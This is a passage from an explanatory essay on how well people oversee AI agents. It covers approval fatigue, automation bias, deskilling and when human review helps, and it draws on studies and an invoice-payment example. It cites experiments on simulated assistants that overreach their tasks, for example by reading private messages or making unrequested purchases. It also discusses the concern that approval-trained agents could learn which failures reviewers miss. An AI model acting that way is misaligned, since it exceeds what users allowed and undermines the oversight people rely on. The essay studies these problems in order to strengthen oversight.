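A refusal can also be unclear. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115 others, and recommended that tools let people distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the clerk refuses to change the bank details, the agent might stop, or it might propose a one-off payment to the new account. The clerk would then have to recognise the same fraud in a different request.

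### Watching, answering once and exchanging questions

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the mathematics of computation to describe how much a person can contribute. They start from the oracle machine, an imaginary computer that can pause, ask an outside source called an oracle a question, and continue with the answer. The developer writes the program, T, and the person acts as the oracle, supplying a function, f, that turns questions into answers. The analysis depends on how T uses the answers, which don't have to be right or even consistent.

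A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different results. If the invoice agent asks whether to sort the payments by date or by supplier, but pays them all either way, its question is not a real query. A question that can only be answered "continue" or "stop" doesn't count either, because stopping produces no result. The number of real queries distinguishes three main kinds of involvement.

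| Kind | What the person does | Formal counterpart | With the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Watches, and can only stop the machine or let it finish | A total function: the input alone determines the machine's result | The manager can halt a payment run but not change it |
| Endpoint action | Gives one final answer, which becomes the result | A many-one reduction: the machine asks the oracle once, at the end, and outputs the answer | The agent offers three ways to settle a disputed invoice and the clerk picks one |
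| Involved interaction | Exchanges questions and answers with the machine, with no fixed limit | A Turing reduction: the machine can ask repeatedly, and each question can depend on earlier answers | The agent asks whether a price rise was expected, then which contract applies, then whether to pay part of the bill now |

The paper's example is a route planner. It can present one route for the driver to accept or ignore, or several routes to choose from. Or the driver can say "I want to visit my sibling" and answer a series of questions, which might end in advice to take the train. In theory, one large choice at the end can replace a fixed list of questions. But 20 yes-or-no questions would become a menu of 2^20 options, just over a million, which nobody could use.

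Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five classes: faults in the machine, in the workflow around it, at the interface between machine and person, in the person, and in outside circumstances such as bad laws or pressure at work. A person who only watches is especially prone to fatigue, or may lack the courage to stop the process. When the person gives only a single final answer, much depends on whether they can understand the machine's output and have enough time. Long exchanges give people the most influence, but they are also tiring, let small biases accumulate, and make it harder to work out afterwards which answer caused the harm.

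The safety driver in the Uber crash had the job of watching the car. According to the final accident report, which Chiodo and colleagues cite, the car first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds because its developers had not programmed it to recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, about as long as a person takes to react. Uber had expected the driver to keep her hands hovering over the wheel, but she had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. Her inattention was a human failure, but Chiodo and colleagues also find failures in their other four classes, including the legal aftermath, in which the driver was held liable and the company was not.

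Approval prompts don't fit neatly into one of these types. If refusing a request ends the task, the person is only monitoring, however many prompts appear. If the agent responds to a refusal by looking for another way to do the task, the person's answers affect the result, and the session is formally an involved interaction. But someone who approves every request contributes no more than someone who only watches. The formal type describes how much influence a person could have, so it takes experiments to find out how much they use.

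### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest such experiment. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with its coding agent in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

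Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. An automated classifier, a separate AI model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier had let through. Both blocked another 137, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

Testers did worse as the prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many requests for approval, but fatigue explains only a small part of the misses. Testers missed 86.4% of the commands overall and about 83% early on, so most of them would probably have approved the dangerous command even if it had been among the first things they saw.

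Fatigue may not explain the entire decline. Anthropic doesn't say how it decided when the dangerous prompt would appear. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly.

There are other reasons not to take 13.6% as the rate for developers in general. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command and may have been less careful than usual. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The study also measured only one kind of mistake, so a tester who refused every request would have had a perfect score despite getting no work done.

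Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study when it announced that automatic checking would become the default for most of its subscribers, and in the same announcement it said that teams using it produce about 25% more finished code changes. Still, the gap between 143 and 937 is too large for small flaws in the study's design to explain. But the study compared automatic checking with people clicking through prompts in the usual way. In an earlier engineering post, Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier would arguably be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

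If the invoice clerk did only as well as these testers, reviewing payments would cost more than it saved. Fraud losses averaged 40 cents per payment, so catching 13.6% of frauds would save about 5 cents per payment, while each review costs 21 cents.

People can do much better under other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people who don't work in software. In one group, 34 participants approved or denied every action that a simulated assistant proposed over a day. Of the 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assistant's assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spent about 8 seconds on each decision.

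Several differences probably helped Yan's participants. Their prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among possibly dozens of routine ones. The two studies also counted different things. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. This counted as a miss because nobody had asked for the call, although many people would have been glad of it.

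Fraud at the invoice company is far rarer than overreach in Yan's simulation. If one payment in 100,000 is fraudulent, a clerk who approves 500 payments a day will see a fraudulent one about every 200 working days. The clerk's position is therefore much more like that of Anthropic's testers, and probably worse.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use, up from the 93% it gave in an earlier post. It takes the high rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. The rate is consistent with that but is weak evidence by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 98% of requests if 98% were harmless. The experiment is better evidence because the right answer was known.

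Surveys support Anthropic's interpretation more directly. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

Many people also choose to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions now start with permission checks switched off. Approval rates exclude all of this because they count only the requests people still see.

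Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They often reject a plan just to revise it, and a plan may contain more to object to, so the difference in rates doesn't measure how much more attention they pay to plans. But users are also well placed to judge whether a plan is what they wanted, while judging a shell command takes technical knowledge and often knowledge of what else is on the machine.

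Better-timed checks can therefore help. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points instead of once at the end. These checks saved the most time when the agent had gone wrong early, because they caught the mistake before the agent had built much on it.

Better displays are a less certain remedy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they were without the interface. People in these studies often defended a wrong answer by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. The test was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise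 in misplaced confidence is a reason to test such displays before relying on them.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike approval fatigue, it can occur without a long series of requests, so it could help explain why testers approved dangerous commands early in a session. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

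The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
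|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares correct suggestions with incorrect ones, not with having no suggestion, so part of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping. A product that was wrong 30% of the time might lose its users' trust after a few weeks. The experiment shows how strongly a trusted suggestion can affect experts, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

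Other experiments report much lower figures, partly because they count something narrower. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, counted only cases in which someone abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, and found a rate of about 7%. Overall, participants did better with the AI than without it. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, although the study may have had too few of them to detect an effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task, found rates between about 4% and 9%, depending on the sample. In both studies, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. People responding to an approval prompt don't have that protection, because they see the agent's proposal first.

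People also tend to defer to AI more when checking or correcting it takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on data labels with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an answer gets harder to verify. It adds that explanations from the AI don't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Most approval screens let a reviewer approve a request with one click, but finding a good reason to refuse it may take several minutes of investigation.

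People may not notice that their checking has failed. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made a hidden mistake. The faulty code passed the automatic tests, but the instructions had warned participants that these covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

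The time participants spent on a task was a better guide to whether they fixed the mistake than how confident they were. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference is the time spent making the repair, but a company could still learn more from timing its reviewers than from asking them how sure they are.

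Seeing a failure may make people review more carefully, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the tests had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the pattern holds, people overseeing an agent that is nearly always right will get very few reminders to look closely.

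### Neglect, or supervision aimed at something else

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude Code usage data to examine how people's oversight changes as they gain experience with an agent over months, which experiments with planted errors don't show. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

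The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most commonly stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These questions can bring a person in at a useful moment, but only if the agent recognises that it is unsure, and an agent that has confidently picked the wrong job to cancel has no reason to ask.

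Anthropic explains the two trends by saying that experienced users supervise differently. They stop approving each step, watch the work as a whole and intervene when something goes wrong. If so, giving up the prompts is sensible, because the prompts weren't achieving much. A less flattering explanation is that people get tired of the prompts, switch them off and intervene too rarely to make up for it. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical than Anthropic, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubles with experience, but experienced users still leave 91% of turns uninterrupted.

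The rise in interruptions is weak evidence for either reading. People who switch off requests can no longer object by clicking no and have to interrupt instead, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if people paid no more attention. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release.

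Developers' descriptions of their work give some support to the favourable reading. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it live and reviewing the result. Approval prompts are only a small part of this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 82.2% said they are more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. A developer who confines an agent to a copy of the project and then approves everything may be supervising quite well.

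Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't report using more safeguards to compensate. Careful code review didn't reliably carry over to approving actions either. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

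Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show cause and effect. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people who relax one check usually tighten another.

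Practice with agents may not make people better at finding mistakes, either. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with agentic tools had no detectable relationship with catching hidden errors, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the errors and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Any long-term loss of skill would therefore matter for oversight.

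Both readings are probably right about different kinds of error. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65% said because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. In Anthropic's data, people similarly interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People seem to supervise much more actively to get the result they want than to prevent rare harm.

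The manager at the invoice company would probably do much the same. If the agent started paying invoices twice or delaying payment to a major supplier, the manager would notice within days and correct it, and might reasonably feel in control. But if the agent acted on a forged letter with new bank details, the payment would look like any other on the list.

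## When a human check improves a more capable machine's decisions

A reviewer can miss a forged letter, but can also block a genuine change of bank details and leave an honest supplier unpaid. Whether review does more good than harm depends on how often reviewers make each mistake and how often the machine is wrong. As the machine improves, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions that they could wrongly overturn.

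### The break-even error rate

Suppose the invoice agent decides how to settle disputed invoices, and the clerk can change any of its decisions. Let p be the agent's error rate, c the chance that the clerk corrects a wrong decision, and f the chance that the clerk spoils a right one. After review, the errors the clerk didn't correct remain, along with the new ones the clerk introduced, so the error rate is:

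p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

This is lower than p only if the clerk corrects more decisions than they spoil, so pc has to be greater than (1 − p)f. Rearranging gives the condition for review to help:

p > f / (c + f)

If the clerk corrects half of the wrong decisions and spoils 2% of the right ones, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.52, or about 3.8%. These rates are illustrative, not measured.

| Agent's error rate | Error rate after review | How costly a missed error must be, relative to a wrong correction, for review to pay |
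|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.6% | 0.16 times |
| 10% | 6.8% | 0.36 times |
| 3.8% | 3.8% | Equally costly |
| 1% | 2.5% | 4 times |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 40 times |

The clerk's accuracy is the same in every row. At an error rate of 1%, the agent gets 100 of every 10,000 decisions wrong. The clerk corrects 50 of these but spoils 198 of the 9,900 right ones. At this error rate, a clerk who corrects half of the agent's errors improves the overall result only if the clerk spoils fewer than about one in 200 right decisions.

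In Yan's study of a simulated assistant, reviewers caught 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assistant's tasks (c) and wrongly rejected 5.9% of the others (f). At those rates, review prevents more mistakes than it causes only if more than about 9% of actions overreach. Review helped in the study because more than a third did. If only one action in a hundred had overreached, reviewers with the same rates would have made far more mistakes than they prevented.

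Both rates may fall, though, as the clerk comes to trust the agent and changes fewer decisions. If the clerk stops changing decisions altogether, c and f are both zero, and the review does no harm but wastes the clerk's wages.

### Errors that cost more than others

The last column of the table accounts for differences in how serious mistakes are. Ignoring the reviewer's wages, review is worthwhile if a missed error is more than (1 − p)f / pc times as harmful as a wrong correction. For the agent that errs 1% of the time, that is about four times. A hospital might well accept four needless second opinions to prevent one missed cancer, even though review increases the total number of mistakes.

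Fraud is a more extreme case. With one fraudulent payment in 100,000 and the same illustrative clerk, review is worthwhile only if a missed fraud costs about 4,000 times as much as a wrongly blocked payment. A fraud costs the company €40,000, so blocking an honest payment would have to cost less than €10. The earlier estimate that reviewing payments roughly pays for itself left out the cost of wrongly blocked payments. If each one costs €10 in phone calls and late fees, false alarms cost 20 cents per payment reviewed, which cancels the savings from catching fraud even without counting the clerk's wages.

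The value of a check also depends on whether the reviewer can replace a decision or only stop it. A clerk only has to notice an error to stop a payment, but must also know the right answer to correct it. If the clerk stops a good payment by mistake, someone can release it the next day. The power to stop a machine's decisions can therefore be useful even when the machine is too good for people to correct. However, stopping a decision leaves the work undone, so someone still has to settle the disputed invoice.

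Stopping a machine isn't always safe. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. But an aircraft in flight has to be kept stable, so something must take over what the machine was doing. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they shouldn't build the process.

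### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

The condition applies to any group of decisions, so a company can review only the groups where the agent often errs. Suppose the agent is wrong 1% of the time overall but can flag the 5% of decisions that contain three quarters of its errors. The error rate among flagged decisions is 15%, far above the threshold. The overall error rate falls to about 0.7% if the clerk reviews only those decisions, but rises to 2.5% if the clerk reviews everything.

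This only works if there is a reliable way to identify the doubtful cases. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether a model's own confidence could identify them. They gave questions on general knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Their system used the model's answer when the model was confident and could use the people's answer when it wasn't.

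The model alone got 68.9% of the questions right, a majority vote of the people got 49.9%, and the combination got 69.3%. The model was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect way of choosing between them would have reached about 78%. The combination gained only 0.4 of those 8.9 points because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. A stronger model's confidence might match its accuracy better, but people could probably also help it on fewer questions.

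A checker can help without being more capable overall if it works differently. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) uses the same accounting as the condition above to study AI models checking AI models. The study gave three models 150 competition mathematics questions, took each model's most common answer from 16 attempts, and replaced it if enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different answer. When the weakest model made the further attempts, the replacements lowered the accuracy of both stronger models when only five or six of the eight had to agree.

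The researchers got better results when they had each model write programs to solve the questions and then ran them. When six of the eight programs had to agree, this corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and spoiled none. The same model wrote the original answers and the programs, so the gain can't have come from a more capable checker. A clerk who phones the supplier also uses a different method, and may do more good than one who rereads the agent's reasoning.

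### Comparisons of people, AI and both together

The best-known summary of the evidence on people working with AI is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes two results to look for in such experiments. One is "augmentation", in which a person does better with AI than without it, and the other is "synergy", in which the two together do better than either alone.

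Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but fell short of whichever partner was better alone by 0.23. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, as the error-rate condition would suggest.

Most of the systems in that analysis predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 results also included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

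This comparison is demanding because chance will sometimes inflate the result of whichever partner did better in a given experiment. The results also varied enormously between studies, and the team hand-checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. But the two analyses share almost no studies and reach similar conclusions. The combination did better where people and AI divided the work, though those experiments may also differ from the others in other ways.

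Individual studies give a better sense of the sizes involved.

| Task and measure | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing written cases, average score | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Mixed questions, share correct | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Questions on which the AI was least confident, share correct | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Breast screening, share of cancers found | 73.8% | Not tested | 80.5% |

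*Augmentation or erosion?* reports the diagnosis figures, which come from a randomised trial of doctors with and without GPT-4. The doctors would have scored far higher by copying the model's answers. They may have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did, or they may have rejected good advice. Automation bias can't fully explain the gap, because doctors who accepted everything the model suggested would have scored close to it. The trial used written cases, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-4.

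The two middle rows come from Xu and colleagues, who showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions included good ones and by 5.3 points where the model was wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance. So people improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions and did little to catch the model's errors, as an overseer is meant to do.

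The breast-screening trial, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, was much larger, with 105,934 women in Sweden. Screening with AI support found more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, cut the reading workload by 44%, and left the rate of false alarms unchanged. This is strong evidence for giving radiologists AI, but it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases, has a similar limitation. Reviewers with an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and over 25% faster, but they were compared with unaided reviewers, not with the AI alone.

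Averaging a person's judgement with a machine's doesn't reliably help either. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared forecasts of how business ventures would turn out. Averaging the best human forecaster's predictions with the best model's didn't improve on the model alone, and neither did any other pairing of a person with a model. The people and models made their forecasts separately, so the study didn't test whether they might do better by discussing them.

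### What a person knows that the machine doesn't

A person who is less accurate overall than a machine can still improve its decisions if they have information it lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the person and the AI as each drawing on part of a common pool of information. How much the person can add depends on how much their parts overlap and whether the person notices the overlap. The paper uses the term "correlation neglect" for treating the AI's answer as independent confirmation when both have relied on the same document, which makes the person too confident.

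Suppose the clerk and the agent both read the forged letter and find it convincing. Their agreement is little more evidence than one opinion, since both are judging the same forgery. If the clerk instead calls the supplier on a number from an old contract, the answer is strong evidence even if the clerk is a poor judge of letters. The formula uses c for both kinds of check and doesn't distinguish between them. A company deciding whether to keep a reviewer should therefore ask what the reviewer will find out, as well as how skilled they are.

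Most of these experiments also use questions with known answers. It is harder to score whether a machine is acting as people would want or hiding something from them. Xu and colleagues included three tests of detecting deception, and a majority vote of people beat the model on one, by 83.3% to 81.7%, a difference of one question in 60. People may have more of an advantage on these judgments than on general knowledge, but this result is very weak evidence for it.

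### The irony of automation

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation itself reduces the reviewer's skill, which the condition treats as fixed. Engineers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to handle whatever they couldn't automate. The remaining tasks are the hardest parts of the job, and the operator no longer gets practice on the easy ones.

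She pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. People also forget knowledge they rarely need. An operator who has been controlling a plant already has a picture of its current state and what it will do next, while one who has only been watching must build that picture during the emergency. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over, so the operator needs above-average skill when they are likely to be out of practice.

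Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Automatic alarms can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

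Her most serious objection, which applies even to an alert and skilled operator, is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". If a computer makes decisions faster than a person, using more information and more precise criteria, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. They can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it isn't clear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

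The strength of this objection depends partly on the kind of work. Bainbridge's argument is strongest where the only way to check a decision is to make it again. But mathematicians can check a proof without being able to find it, and a clerk can check a bank account number without understanding how the agent schedules payments.

She also worried that the damage would show only after a delay. The operators of her day had mostly run their plants by hand before automation, and the new systems were "riding on their skills". Later operators would never have learned those skills. The invoice company's clerk can recognize a suspicious letter after years of processing invoices, but a successor who has only ever approved the agent's work may not be able to.

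### Doctors who work with and without AI

The best-known recent evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on a random schedule determined which days it was active.

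The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

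Budzyń and colleagues list many good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of this fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The patients may have differed in ways that the adjustments missed, and busier doctors may have hurried. Commenting on the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) points out that it doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

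Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% from before the clinics introduced the software, although that difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had only lost the ability to work unaided, the software should have made up for it. Either they were looking less carefully even with its help, or something else had changed at the clinics.

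A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
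|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in skill.

The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital worried about losing the software, but it is less reassuring for oversight, because an overseer works alongside the machine all the time.

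Other evidence is mixed. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates didn't decline after AI arrived, although doctors may improve over three years anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) followed six doctors and found that training with AI improved the quality of their later work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human expertise, reports that early field studies are consistent with some loss of unaided skill, but that the largest meta-analysis of earlier technologies suggests otherwise.

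If the illustrative clerk's chance of correcting an error fell even modestly, from 50% to 40%, the break-even error rate would rise from 3.8% to 4.8%. Review would then make the decisions of an agent with a 4% error rate slightly worse instead of slightly improving them.

### Whether supervising agents wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight requires attention, critical judgement, knowledge of the subject and awareness of what the agent is doing, and using agents gives people less practice in all four. Agents also produce more material than a person can follow, and they usually don't need correcting, so people disengage.

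Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge didn't discuss. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, this training could produce agents whose work is even easier to approve without thought. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to miss. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the training treats approval as a sign of good work.

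The paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment, and some of its evidence is weak. For example, it cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They may simply have been working less hard at the time, and the study doesn't show that they had become worse at judging essays. The evidence that people disengage from reliable automation is much stronger than the evidence that they permanently lose abilities.

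Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. They respond to the suggestion that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as a long plan unfolds. They agree that better explanations and displays would help, but say that these rely on people's attention, which agents wear down. They reject the idea that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because that assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

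A different objection is that worse oversight of a better machine can still leave fewer errors. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that better AI can weaken oversight because people get less practice at the work. Suppose this is true, and reviewers go from catching 50% of an agent's errors to 10% while the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%. If we ignore correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn, the errors that get through fall from 5% to 0.9% of all decisions, and the public is better off.

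This reply is good when errors are small and independent, as with mispriced invoices, but much weaker when one error can be disastrous or the same fault affects thousands of decisions at once. An average error rate is a poor guide to such cases, and a company that has let its reviewers' skills lapse can't quickly rebuild them. Laws that require human oversight are mostly written on the assumption that the overseer is competent.

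### Pauses, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Some slow down the reviewer's decision. For example, the clerk might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's, say what evidence would change their mind, or verify a fact before a risky payment can go ahead. Others change working conditions through compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts, and an end to productivity targets that reward quick approval. They also propose that reviewers should not benefit from approving the work, and should regularly do the underlying job without AI.

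Some experiments support slowing people down. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which interfaces that encouraged people to think critically reduced their overreliance on AI. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to dislike such interfaces, so a company might find it hard to keep them in place. Making a decision before seeing the machine's also takes time. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

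Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to be enough by itself. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong advice from a model still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. The evidence for breaks and rotation comes mainly from older research into attention and automation, which makes it plausible that they would help. Mitchell and colleagues call for tests of their remedies with agents, and the size of any benefit is unknown until someone runs those tests.

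Having operators practice without the automated system is an old idea. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator if that was not possible. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice at work.

The Polish study is awkward evidence for regular unaided practice as a remedy for deskilling. After the software arrived, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more unaided practice than most employers would schedule. That practice failed to prevent the fall in detection if AI caused it, and the study isn't evidence of deskilling if something else did. The study is therefore hard to use both as a warning and as a reason to expect practice to help, unless the practice includes feedback that ordinary work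 doesn't provide.

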